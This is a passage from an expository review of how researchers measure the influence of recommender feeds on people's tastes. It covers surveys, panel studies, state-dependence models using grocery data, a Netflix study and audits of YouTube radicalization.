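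Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, comparing each person's own values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model detected in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those common in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. In a second study, the correlation with promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

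Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. One explanation is that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say this still needs a causal test. Their engagement data came from only 149 participants over 24 hours, so it can't show whether anyone's values shifted.

### Beliefs about films people haven't seen

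Someone who never watches documentaries may know she dislikes them, or she may have no idea what they're like. To find out which, researchers need to ask what she expects before she chooses what to watch.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, surveyed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that academics run. From March 2023 to May 2024, the second row of the homepage showed each user eight films she hadn't rated. If she said she hadn't seen one, the site asked what rating she expected to give it, from half a star to five stars, and how sure she was, from 1 to 5.

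The site drew three of the eight films at random from a monthly list, four from the user's top 100 predicted favourites and one from recent releases. The list mixed popular, highly rated, new, fast-rising and randomly chosen films from every genre. It began with roughly 10,000 films, but too few people were answering to cover that many. In July 2023 the researchers cut it to about 1,100, which gave them more answers per film.

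The answers seem meaningful. People were surer about popular films, and they were more likely to go on to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. An earlier field experiment on the same site also found that recommendations change these expectations.

The main problem was getting people to answer. The site made 3,004,020 requests and received 28,457 answers, a response rate of just under 1%. Those answers came from 3,199 users, and another 19,182 never answered. Among users who answered at least once, the median person responded to 3.1% of requests.

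Aridor and colleagues found that neither a film's popularity nor how much its ratings varied predicted whether people would answer questions about it. This is some evidence that the answers weren't skewed toward certain kinds of film, but the people who answered may still differ from those who didn't. Keen film fans, for example, may have both firmer expectations and more patience with questions.

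The data are weakest on how recommendations change expectations. On average, only 9.5% of the films a user gave expectations for appeared in her recommendations. Studying these changes properly would require measuring users' expectations before and after a recommendation, with a comparison group that did not receive it.

### Prices, reaction times and regrets

Economists often prefer to ask what people would pay, for example "What is the most you would pay to watch this fight tonight?" To encourage honest answers, they can draw a random price and sell at that price only if it is no higher than the answer. A participant who answers too high risks paying more than the fight is worth to her, and one who answers too low risks missing a price she would have gladly paid.

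What people will pay still depends on more than their tastes. For example, a viewer might get $10 of enjoyment from a good fight and nothing from a bad one. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the fight will be good, and she doesn't mind risk, she'll pay up to $5. If a recommendation raises that chance to 80%, she'll pay up to $8, though she likes fights exactly as much as before. What she'll pay also depends on her income and what else she could watch for free.

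Implicit-association tests infer people's associations from how quickly they sort pictures and words, so participants don't have to describe their feelings. A participant might press one key for boxing pictures and pleasant words and another for cooking pictures and unpleasant words, and then the pairings switch. If she is faster when boxing shares a key with pleasant words, researchers infer that she associates boxing with pleasant things. Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, tracked people's implicit associations with electronic music as well as their explicit responses. These tests make it harder to give a flattering answer on purpose, but one person's score can vary a lot between sittings, and an association isn't the same as a wish to watch or listen.

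Finally, researchers can ask people to look back, with questions such as "Do you regret watching this?" or "Are you glad you got into boxing?" The best-known collection of regrets about recommendations is the YouTube Regrets dataset. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) points out that this dataset is available only in aggregate, without user profiles. Outsiders therefore can't connect a regret to what the person watched earlier, or check whether they still felt it a year later.

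Complaint buttons are a poor substitute for surveys. The same paper found that about 29% of sampled users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had given negative feedback on at least one video. We don't know how many of the other 71% were unhappy but never pressed the button.

### Following the same people over time

A panel is a survey that puts the same questions to the same people more than once. To study a feed, researchers would ideally start with a baseline survey and then randomly assign people to feeds. They would repeat the questions partway through (the midline) and when the exposure ends (the endline). A follow-up some months later would show how much of the effect lasts. Here are some invented results for how much two groups like combat videos, out of 10:

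| | Baseline | Midline | Endline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat-heavy feed | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Comparison feed | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The effect is 0.7 points at the midline, 1.0 at the endline and 0.2 at the follow-up. A study that stopped at the endline would not have shown that most of the effect faded.

Researchers can skip the baseline for some questions if they assign people at random. Gauthier and colleagues asked about warmth towards the parties both before and after the experiment, but about policy priorities only afterwards. They can still compare priorities fairly between groups, but they can't tell which individuals changed theirs. A baseline also makes estimates more precise. If people's answers at the two dates have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers removes about half of the variance in the second (0.7² = 0.49), so researchers need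 only about half as many participants for the same precision.

More frequent surveys show how quickly an effect develops. A Bluesky experiment surveyed participants every week for two months, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

Without random assignment, researchers can mistake selection for change, even with an excellent panel. Suppose heavy and light users of an app both start out rating the other party 35. A year later, the heavy users give it 25 and the light users 33. The app may have made the heavy users more hostile. Or they may have already been getting angrier about an election and spent more time on the app because of it. Comparing each person with her earlier self accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for differences in how their views were already changing.

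### What can go wrong in a panel

People drop out of panels, which can bias the results if those who leave differ from those who stay. In the X experiment, 22.7% of participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Suppose each group started with 1,000 people, so that 773 remain in one and 791 in the other. If the 18 extra people who left would have rated the other party 50 points lower than everyone else, losing them raises their group's average by about 1.1 points. A 50-point gap is an extreme assumption, but some of the effects researchers look for are not much bigger than 1.1 points. Gauthier and colleagues checked for selective dropout and concluded that it did not explain their results.

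Taking a survey can also change people. A question about the other party may prompt someone to think about it for the first time, and she may later repeat her old answer to seem consistent. If both groups take the same surveys, much of this cancels out, unless the questions change how people react to the feed, for example by making them notice hostile posts. Researchers can test for this by having a random subset skip the earlier surveys.

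Then there is measurement error. Someone might answer 40 today and 50 tomorrow for no particular reason. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. If a measure is equally reliable in both surveys, and answers vary equally widely in each, then:

reliability of measured change = (reliability − correlation over time) ÷ (1 − correlation over time)

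If a measure has a reliability of 0.8 and its scores in two waves correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change scores is 0.33. Two thirds of the variance in people's measured changes would then be noise, even though the measure is quite good. Noise affects averages much less. If thermometer scores have an SD of 20, a panel of 1,000 people can estimate its average change with a standard error of about half a point. So a panel may provide strong evidence that a group changed by 2 points on average without reliably showing which members changed.

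Averaging won't help if people start using the scale differently. After months of reading furious posts, someone might give a mildly annoying politician a 50 instead of the 35 they would once have given. Researchers can check for this by having participants rate the same short description of a fictional politician in every survey. Switching from interviewers to online forms mid-study can also shift the answers.

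Participants may also guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers. If researchers pay someone to switch feeds and then ask whether she is angrier, she can probably work out what they expect. Mixing the question in with unrelated ones helps. Researchers can also tell a randomly chosen group what result they expect and see how much this changes their answers. If even telling people directly makes little difference, guessing is unlikely to explain a large effect.

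### When the changed person is the judge

One way to decide whether a change was benign is to ask the person afterwards. If she now loves boxing and says she's glad, that seems like a good reason not to worry. She knows more about boxing than she used to, and people had to acquire many of the tastes they value most.

The feed may also have changed the standards she judges by. Suppose two women start out alike. One feed turns the first into a boxing fan who never reads the news, and another turns the second into a news addict who thinks boxing is barbaric. A year later, each is glad about how she turned out and would hate to be like the other. If later endorsement were enough, both feeds would pass the test, and so would a feed that simply made people more pleased with themselves.

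Endorsement is still evidence that a change was benign, but often weak evidence. Suppose 90% of people endorse a benign change afterwards and 80% endorse a harmful one. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the change was benign by only 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8), while regret doubles the odds that it was harmful (0.2 ÷ 0.1). Regret is stronger evidence in this example because most people come to approve of their changes either way. But regret might only reflect a friend's disapproval, and a survey of current users will miss people who regretted the change so much that they quit.

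People also tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, so someone may endorse a change without realizing how big it was. Researchers could show her the answers she gave at baseline before asking whether she is glad her views changed.

Researchers could also ask a viewer in advance whether she would be glad if, a year from now, she watched mostly boxing and hardly any news. If she says yes and is still glad after the change, a shift in her standards can't explain her approval. But her earlier judgment isn't neutral either. Someone who has never watched a fight may reject boxing out of ignorance, and many people would have turned down an education they later valued.

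The hardest case is someone who objected to a change in her preferences beforehand and approves of it afterwards. Asking her again won't settle whether she learned something or lost something. In a randomized study, researchers could show her reasons for approving to similar people in the comparison group, who also objected at baseline but haven't been through the change. If they find the reasons convincing, it's more likely that she learned something. If they don't, she may have lost something, or they may need experience she has had, such as watching boxing, to appreciate her reasons.

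## Statistical models that separate habit from fixed taste

Most viewers never take part in a panel survey, so researchers often have only a list of past choices. Economists have long tried to work out from such lists whether choosing something once makes people more likely to choose it again. James Heckman set out the problem in his 1981 research on labour markets. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may itself make a job harder to find (state dependence), or some people may have had more trouble finding jobs all along (unobserved heterogeneity). Economists use the term "spurious state dependence" for cases where lasting differences between people look like an effect of the past.

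Much of the later work uses supermarket records, because households tend to buy the same brands repeatedly and the records show what they paid. Buying groceries isn't much like using a feed, but a repeat purchase, like a fourth evening of boxing videos, could come from habit or from a fixed taste.

The standard model gives each item a score, or utility, for each person on each occasion:

utility = a + γL + ε

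Here a is the person's lasting taste for the item, L is 1 if she chose it last time and 0 otherwise, and ε stands for passing influences such as mood. She picks the item with the highest utility. Under the usual assumption about ε, her probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(a + γL). Studies of shopping add a term for price. The number γ measures state dependence. If it is positive, choosing boxing tonight raises her chance of choosing it tomorrow, and if it is zero, her past choices have no effect.

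To estimate γ correctly, researchers have to let a differ between people. Suppose 500 viewers choose boxing on 80% of evenings and cooking on the rest, while another 500 choose boxing on 20% and cooking on the rest. Yesterday's choice doesn't affect today's for any of them, so the true γ is 0. On Monday, 400 of the boxing fans and 100 of the cooking fans watch boxing. On Tuesday, 80% of those 400 and 20% of those 100 watch it again, for a total of 340 out of 500, or 68%. Of the 500 who watched cooking on Monday, 160, or 32%, watch boxing on Tuesday. A researcher who gave everyone the same a would estimate γ at about 0.75.

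Data from a third evening would reveal this mistake. Half of the people who watched cooking on Monday and boxing on Tuesday watch boxing on Wednesday, compared with 76% of those who watched boxing on both evenings. If everyone had the same taste and only the previous evening mattered, both figures would be 68%.

But when habits build up over many evenings, even a very long viewing record may not separate them from fixed taste. In one example, each viewer has a bag containing one boxing ticket and one cooking ticket. Every evening she draws a ticket at random, watches what it says, and puts it back with another of the same kind. All viewers start out identical, and every choice strengthens the habit. The chance that a viewer watches boxing on the first two evenings is ½ × ⅔, or ⅓. A second population never forms habits, but its viewers' fixed chances of choosing boxing are spread evenly from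 0 to 100%. Their average chance of watching boxing on the first two evenings is also ⅓. The two populations match for every possible sequence of choices, however long.

The two explanations predict different behavior only if someone intervenes. If everyone in the example had to watch boxing on the first evening, viewers who form habits would choose it two thirds of the time on the second, while viewers with fixed tastes would still choose it half the time. Without such an intervention, the answer depends on what researchers assume. Keane (1997) warns in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior* that estimates of how much each explanation contributes always rest on assumptions about the mathematical form of habits and taste differences.

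### Ignoring habit exaggerates differences in taste

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and leave out a real effect of past choices on present ones. The model then attributes all the repetition to differences in taste, so people look more set in their preferences than they are. Keane found this in Nielsen's records of ketchup purchases. In one model without an effect of past purchases, households' fixed attachments to particular products accounted for between 36% and 63% of the unexplained variation in utility, depending on the product. When he added that effect, the range fell to between 9% and 23%.

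Researchers who assume that habits don't exist could therefore wrongly conclude that a feed's recommender didn't change what people want. They would mistake a viewer whom the feed got interested in boxing for someone who had always loved it.

Keane then allowed for more and more differences between households, and the effect of past purchases shrank but did not disappear. In a simpler model, of a kind common in marketing research, having bought a ketchup last time was worth about as much as a 27-cent price cut. In his fullest model, which allowed for seven kinds of difference, it was worth about 5 cents. The effect faded slowly, with nearly 40% of it left ten purchases later.

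In simulations with the fullest model, a price promotion raised a ketchup's sales by 313% at first but by only about 12% in the long run, after the price went back to normal. Similarly, a feed that heavily promotes boxing might greatly change what people watch this month but have only a small effect on what they choose next year.

### Margarine and orange juice

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi tried more thoroughly to rule out other explanations for repeat purchases in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (2009). They used records from 1993 to 1995 for 429 households that bought margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice.

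Their first concern was that earlier studies had usually assumed that tastes follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Suppose instead that half of households love a brand and half dislike it. A model that assumes a bell curve would predict many lukewarm households that switch often. If most households in fact always buy the brand or never do, the model can only fit the data by raising γ.

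Dubé and colleagues modeled the distribution of tastes as a sum of several bell curves, which can have more than one peak. The distribution of taste for Shedd's, a margarine brand, had two peaks. Five curves fit the data much better than one, and ten fit no better than five. Even with five curves, the models fit better when they included an effect of the last purchase.

Discounts allowed the researchers to separate habit from taste. When a household that normally buys Tropicana buys Minute Maid because it's discounted, we can see whether it stays with Minute Maid after the discount ends. Households that bought Minute Maid at a discount chose it again 74% of the time, while it made up 43% of purchases overall. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who buy Minute Maid at a discount may already have liked it more than average.

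As a further check, the researchers shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. Shuffling preserves the effect of lasting tastes but removes any effect of one purchase on the next. For margarine, including the previous purchase no longer improved the fit. For orange juice, it still improved the fit score by 25 points, compared with 94 in the true order, so some of the apparent habit may still have been differences in taste.

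Another possibility is that people go through phases. A family might buy a sweeter juice for a few months while a grandparent is staying, without any purchase causing the next. Economists call these phases "autocorrelated errors". Dubé and colleagues reasoned that a household in such a phase would buy the juice even at full price, whereas one that bought it only because of a discount is probably not in a phase. If phases explained the repetition, households should show no loyalty to brands they bought at a discount. But they were about as loyal to those brands as to brands bought at full price for orange juice, and only slightly less loyal for margarine.

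They also found that the prices a household faced at its previous purchase helped predict its current choice. This would happen if those prices affected what the household bought then, and that purchase affected what it chooses now. However, the researchers acknowledge that old prices may also shape what people think is a fair price today.

They then asked why buying a brand once would lead a shopper to buy it again. Shoppers may repeat their last purchase because looking for alternatives takes effort. If so, displaying a rival brand prominently, which makes it easy to find, should weaken their loyalty to the brand they last bought. Displays increased sales of the displayed brands but left the estimated loyalty almost unchanged.

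People may also stick with a brand because they have learned what it's like and are unsure about the others. If so, loyalty to the last purchase should weaken as they gain experience. The researchers found no clear sign of this, either when they compared shoppers over 35 with younger ones or when they counted how often each household had bought each brand.

This last result may not carry over to feeds. Most of these shoppers had known the brands for years, so they had little left to learn. New videos appear in feeds all the time, as new programmes do on television, and Dubé and colleagues mention a study of television by Moshkin and Shachar (2002) which found that learning did explain repeated choices.

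They call the effect that remained after all these tests loyalty. For the median household, it was worth 28% of the average price of margarine and 21% of the average price of orange juice. For a quarter of households, it was worth at least 75% of the price of margarine. But the model makes the same predictions whether buying a brand makes people like it more or makes switching feel like a nuisance. A positive γ for boxing videos would be just as ambiguous. The viewer might have come to love boxing, built up what Becker and Murphy call consumption capital, or found it tiresome to pick something else.

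### Records that start in the middle

Purchase records nearly always begin after people have been shopping for years. If a household's last purchase before the records began was Tropicana, the household may have a strong taste for Tropicana, or it may have bought one carton on offer and kept buying the brand out of habit. Economists call this ambiguity the initial-conditions problem, and better controls for taste don't solve it.

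Researchers have tended to take one of two shortcuts. Some treat the household's starting brand as random, which overstates habit because every later purchase of that brand looks like a result of the first, even though many reflect taste. Others assume that the household starts with no loyalty to any brand, which understates habit because it attributes the first purchase entirely to taste.

Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, measured how much this matters. They simulated 2,000 shoppers over 30 trips with a known average γ, then applied the same methods to two sets of real margarine purchases.

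| Estimated average γ | Starting brand treated as chance | No loyalty at the start | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers (true value 1.00) | 3.04 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Margarine, 1993–1995 | 3.10 | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Margarine, 2006–2011 | 2.64 | 0.65 | 1.03 |

Simonov and colleagues say the bias can be as large as a factor of 2 to 2.5. Dubé and colleagues had used the 1993–1995 data and assumed no loyalty at the start, so their estimate of loyalty was too low.

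The errors are this large because people rarely switch brands. In the simulation, 45% of shoppers never left the brand they started with, and their purchase records can't show whether habit or taste kept them there. The two shortcuts gave nearly the same answer only with about 100 purchases per shopper, which would take well over a decade to collect.

The correction calculates how likely each household would be, given its tastes, to have arrived at each brand after shopping for a long time in a stable market. Assuming a stable market is reasonable for margarine but harder to defend for a feed, where the options keep changing as the system learns about the user. A platform has an advantage over a supermarket because it can observe a user's first session, but that user has already spent years watching television and perhaps years on a rival app.

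Researchers can also use the shortcuts as a quick test for habit. In the simulations, both gave estimates close to zero when there was no habit, so two clearly positive estimates suggest that habit exists. When past purchases made people less likely to buy again, the true value no longer fell between the two estimates. This could be a problem with feeds, because viewers get bored.

### When people consume something they didn't choose

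All these studies rely on price changes to get people to switch. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, point out that a discount may come with advertising or a better place on the shelf. If those outlast the discount, people will keep buying the brand even if their earlier purchase had no effect on them. Levine and Seiler say the ideal experiment would randomly assign some customers to switch products.

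Free upgrades in car rental can help separate habit from fixed taste, because a customer who books a small car sometimes drives a larger one. Sudhir and Yang (2014) used this mismatch between choice and consumption to study later bookings. Suppose two customers both book small cars and only one is upgraded. If the upgraded customer is more likely to book a large car next time, driving one probably made the difference. This comparison would be misleading if companies gave upgrades mainly to customers who were about to move to larger cars anyway. Sudhir and Yang found evidence of this effect, called state dependence, but also found that estimates of it may be too high if they ignore such mismatches.

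Levine and Seiler used hurricanes to separate habit from fixed taste. People stock up on bottled water before a storm, shops run short, and some customers have to buy an unfamiliar brand. Levine and Seiler identified households affected by fourteen hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, and based their main analysis on 2,201 that bought water regularly. Around the time of a storm, the share of brands that were new to the household rose from about 20% to 30%.

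They first showed in a simulation why a storm helps separate habit from fixed taste. Shoppers with strong tastes and no habits bought the same brand as last time on about 65% of trips, and so did shoppers with weaker tastes and some habit. After a shortage, the shoppers without habits went straight back to their usual brands, while the others took several weeks.

The real households returned to their earlier brands as soon as the storm was over. Before a storm, 66.1% of their purchases matched the previous brand, and during it 60.0% did. On their first trip afterwards, 68.2% bought the same brand as on their last trip before the storm. The small rise from 66.1% could easily be chance, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about half a percentage point.

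Levine and Seiler applied the method of Simonov and colleagues, the most careful version of the standard model, to bottled water, using ordinary price changes. They found a clear habit, similar in size to the one for margarine. But the effect this implied for shoppers after a storm was far outside the range that their hurricane data, a natural experiment, allowed. Either the price-based estimates still contain something other than habit, or a purchase in an emergency affects people differently from an ordinary one. Levine and Seiler favour the first explanation because they found that people bought brands of normal price and popularity during storms.

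Their result covers only limited exposure, though, since most households had to switch brands of water on only one trip. Levine and Seiler also describe a study by Figueroa and colleagues (2021) of an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands. Shops were short of those beers for several weeks, and the brands had smaller market shares afterwards. Perhaps several weeks of drinking another beer can change a preference even if buying another water once can't.

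The equivalent in a feed would be anything that changes what people watch for reasons unrelated to their tastes. For example, a fault might make an app play a boxing clip to some of the people who clicked on a cooking clip. Researchers could compare them with the people who clicked on the cooking clip and saw it. The equivalent of a shortage might be a rights dispute that removes all boxing for two weeks, and researchers could check whether boxing fans start watching it again as soon as it comes back. A platform could also reserve a place in the feed for clips picked at random.

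Any of these designs would be more complicated in a feed than in a supermarket, because a feed changes with what the user has viewed, while a shelf looks the same to a customer whatever she bought last week. The platform would have to keep the accidental views out of the user's stored history, or researchers would have to test her later with a same-menu comparison.

### The Netflix study

The largest study to apply a model of this kind to a recommender is Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. Most of its authors worked at Netflix. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million American users, who had roughly 7,000 films and series to choose from. Each day, a user either watches one title or watches nothing. Her utility from a title is:

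utility = (her current preferences × the title's features) + recommendation bonus + ε

The features are lists of numbers that the model learns from what people watch. For example, the numbers for *Love Is Blind* are close to those for *Married at First Sight* and far from those for action films. The bonus is the extra appeal a title gets from its position on the homepage, with separate values for the large banner at the top, the 25 most prominent places and the 100 most prominent. It combines two effects of the position, which makes people aware of the title and leads them to expect they'll like it.

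In this model, a user's current preferences come entirely from her viewing history. A neural network gives each title she has watched a weight, adds up the weighted titles, and turns the result into a list of preferences that changes as she watches more. This list replaces both the fixed taste a and the habit term γL in the standard model.

Netflix recommends horror films to people who are likely to enjoy them, so the researchers can't assume that everyone who watches a recommended film does so because of the recommendation. They compare users and titles that look alike on the information available to the recommender, and treat any remaining differences in what Netflix showed as random, an assumption called conditional exogeneity. The assumption is plausible because the system tries out some titles at random to learn about them, but it would fail if the recommender acted on some clue to a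 user's tastes that the model leaves out. Zielnicki and colleagues got similar bonuses when they used data from randomized experiments instead, which is good evidence that the assumption isn't badly wrong.

They also tested the model's predictions. In an experiment with eight arms of about a million users each, Netflix spent five weeks showing more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers calculated where the lost viewing went. If people watch the displaced titles 100 fewer times and a baking show 5 more times, 5% of the lost viewing has moved to that show, a share economists call a diversion ratio. The model, fitted to a control group, predicted these ratios well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual values.

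So the model is good at predicting what people will watch when the homepage changes. But as with the model by Wang and colleagues, accurate predictions don't confirm that it describes people's tastes correctly.

The researchers used the model to estimate how much viewing would fall under other recommenders. They estimated a drop of 16% with random recommendations, 12% with the most popular titles recommended to everyone, and 4% with a standard method from about ten years earlier.

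They also asked why people who get a recommendation for a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They split the gap into three parts:

| Part of the gap | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How much likelier the chosen users were to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
| Exposure | How much a recommendation would affect an average user | 6.8% |
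| Targeting | How much more the chosen users respond than an average user would | 41.9% |

Recommendations still matter despite the low figure for exposure. By the model's estimate, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she will watch it, though from a very low base. Exposure and targeting are also both effects of the recommendation, so it causes 48.7% of the gap in total. Suppose the chosen users watched a title 1,000 more times than the same number of average users who weren't recommended it. The chosen users would have watched it 513 more times even without the recommendation, which would account for the other 487.

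The figure for targeting depends partly on the form of the model. The model gives a title the same bonus for every user, so it can make some users respond more strongly than others only because they were already closer to choosing the title or because of what else they could watch. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. Some users may trust recommendations much more than others.

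None of these shares measures how much of the "selection" Netflix itself created. A user who was likely to watch a boxing film anyway may have acquired that taste from last year's recommendations. The researchers place their work in the tradition that began with Heckman, but say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in "decoupling these two channels", meaning the effect of past choices and lasting differences between people.

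The model's design makes it hard to separate habit from fixed taste. Suppose people who have watched three boxing films are much more likely to watch a fourth. The model will learn this pattern whether the first three films gave them a taste for boxing or only revealed one. If we used it to simulate a recommender that gets more people to watch three boxing films, it would predict more demand for a fourth in either case. That prediction would be wrong if the films had only revealed a taste, because most of the new viewers wouldn't share it.

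Netflix's random trials could help answer the question. The company could show the same menu to users whose homepages had randomly included or left out a boxing film some months earlier, and compare what the two groups choose. The 35 days in this study would be too short to show whether a new taste lasts.

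## Records of real users and the dispute over what they show

Netflix can study its recommendations in detail because it knows what it put on each user's homepage. Outside researchers usually know only what people did, such as which videos they opened or which books they rated. They have used several kinds of records, all of them incomplete.

| Record | What it contains | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
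| Comment history | Public comments and their dates | Videos people watched in silence, and all recommendations |
| Browsing panel | Web addresses that volunteers visited, on and off the platform | Recommendations they ignored, and often anything on their phones |
| Browser extension | Addresses, plus copies of the pages | Phone apps |
| Rating history | Scores people gave to items | Items they ignored, or used without rating |
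| Donated data | A company's records about a user, which she requests and passes on | Items the service showed her that she didn't open |

The items a site chooses to show can shape even a long rating history. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) describes how MovieLens asks new users about groups of films, then shows them a personalized list of mostly well-known films to rate.

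### Commenters who moved to the far right

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Her evidence, like that of most early critics, was anecdotal. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for signs of radicalization in 72 million comments on 349 channels.

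They sorted 281 of the channels into three groups. "Intellectual Dark Web" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, discuss controversial subjects without necessarily taking extreme positions. "Alt-lite" channels flirt with white supremacist ideas but disown the ideology, and "Alt-right" channels promote it. The other 68 channels belonged to popular media outlets.

The researchers then followed 1.25 million people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos. Of those they could still track in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video, compared with around 5% of people who had commented only on the media channels. About 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the two milder groups. Ribeiro and colleagues called this strong evidence of radicalization, but said it gave little insight into the causes.

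There are other ways to read the numbers. Everyone in the 2017 group started with no Alt-right comments, so any change in that count had to be an increase. Someone who had watched Alt-right videos for years, and commented on one every other year, could look like a new recruit. The 12% also leaves out people who stopped commenting. The 60,000 are about 5% of the original 1.25 million.

The media channels are a weak comparison too, because they include *GQ*, *Glamour* and *Wired*, whose viewers may care less about politics. Alt-right channels had published just over 20% of their videos before 2016, so people had much more to comment on afterwards.

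The team also collected over 2 million video recommendations in 2019, without logging in. Simulated viewers who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, they did so about 0.05% of the time. Neither figure measures what YouTube had recommended to the actual commenters, whose recommendations depended on their own histories and on earlier versions of the algorithm.

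### Following viewers on and off YouTube

Browsing panels also capture people who never comment. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used desktop browsing data that the market research company Nielsen recorded from 309,813 Americans between 2016 and 2019. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, though the group who mainly watched them did not grow. The share for channels that the researchers called "anti-woke", which overlap with the Intellectual Dark Web, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

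The researchers reasoned that if recommendations were driving people to the far right, people would watch more far-right material on YouTube than expected from their other browsing, they would reach it mainly from other YouTube videos, and it would become more common as a session went on.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little sign that recommendations led YouTube users to far-right videos. People who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Only 36% of far-right video views came directly after another YouTube video, while 41% came from other websites. For left-leaning videos, 40% of views came directly after another YouTube video. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were slightly more common near the beginning. The researchers concluded that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences,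 though they said their evidence could not rule out an effect of recommendations.

The 36% figure probably understates the role of recommendations. Another 8% of far-right views came from the homepage, which also recommends videos, and the panel data could misclassify a recommended video in a background tab as an arrival from another website. The session test would also miss an influence that builds up over months, and 80% of sessions contained just one video.

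One result looks more like influence. People who watched at least four far-right videos in a single session later watched about 31 seconds more far-right video a day than similar people who had not (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 50 seconds). But a growing interest in the far right could cause both the session and the later viewing, and the researchers warn against treating the difference as causal.

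The panel's biggest gap was that it didn't record videos that YouTube recommended but people didn't choose. If YouTube had recommended far-right videos to everyone, and only those who already liked them clicked, the browsing records could look much the same as if it had recommended them only to fans.

### Viewers who had already subscribed

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) partly filled this gap. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube video page they visited, usually with about 20 recommendations beside the video. Many had answered questions about race and gender in a 2018 survey.

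Only 15% of participants watched anything from an "alternative" channel, a category that includes Joe Rogan's, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. A few people did most of the watching. For extremist channels, 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the viewing time. Hostility towards women in the 2018 survey strongly predicted how much people watched. In the researchers' model, people with the lowest hostility scores watched alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and those with the highest watched for 383 minutes. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels.

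Chen and colleagues also counted how many people went down a "rabbit hole", adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Participants who met it and all those above |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% |
| It came from a more extreme type of channel than the video before | 5.4% |
| They didn't subscribe to that channel | 4.7% |
| They didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% |

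This is good evidence that in late 2020 YouTube's recommendations rarely took people directly from ordinary videos to channels like these. But if the sample is representative, 3% of American adults is nearly 8 million people in about five months, though watching one such video is far from being radicalized.

The last two conditions also leave out anyone whom recommendations had persuaded to subscribe before the study. For example, someone who clicked on a recommended video in 2017, liked it and subscribed would count in 2020 as having sought the channel out.

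### What happened before the records began

The man's case is a problem for all the evidence that people's viewing matches their existing tastes. By 2020 he might hold resentful views, visit far-right websites and follow links from them to YouTube. Hosseinmardi's and Chen's studies would both show that his viewing matched his tastes, but neither could show where those tastes came from.

These records may start too late to show how recommendations changed people. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce "borderline" content, and it later claimed a 70% drop in the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues measured viewing after that change. Many of their participants had already been using YouTube for years when they took the 2018 survey. The researchers acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have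 increased some participants' resentment, so the people most open to influence may have already changed.

They also found that people's attitudes were stable. Racial resentment in 2018 correlated at 0.92 with racial resentment in 2020, so it is unlikely that many people moved far relative to others in those two years. The correlation would be just as high if everyone's resentment had risen equally, though, and stability after 2018 doesn't show how people formed their attitudes before then.

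Evidence of drift has the opposite weakness. A woman who moves from Joe Rogan to white supremacist channels may be following recommendations, or her politics may have hardened after an election or a change of friends. Her viewing history fits both explanations, like those of the two viewers of combat clips discussed earlier. Someone who already believes that feeds radicalize people can therefore accept Ribeiro's results and explain away Chen's, and a sceptic can do the reverse.

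In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues later tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of taste. They used automated accounts that first copied real users' viewing and then followed only recommendations. The videos these accounts watched were less partisan on average than those the users watched. This result also dates from after the 2019 change. Records would be more informative if they began before people joined a platform, included what it showed them, and came with surveys of their attitudes from the start.

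### A year of viewing between two surveys

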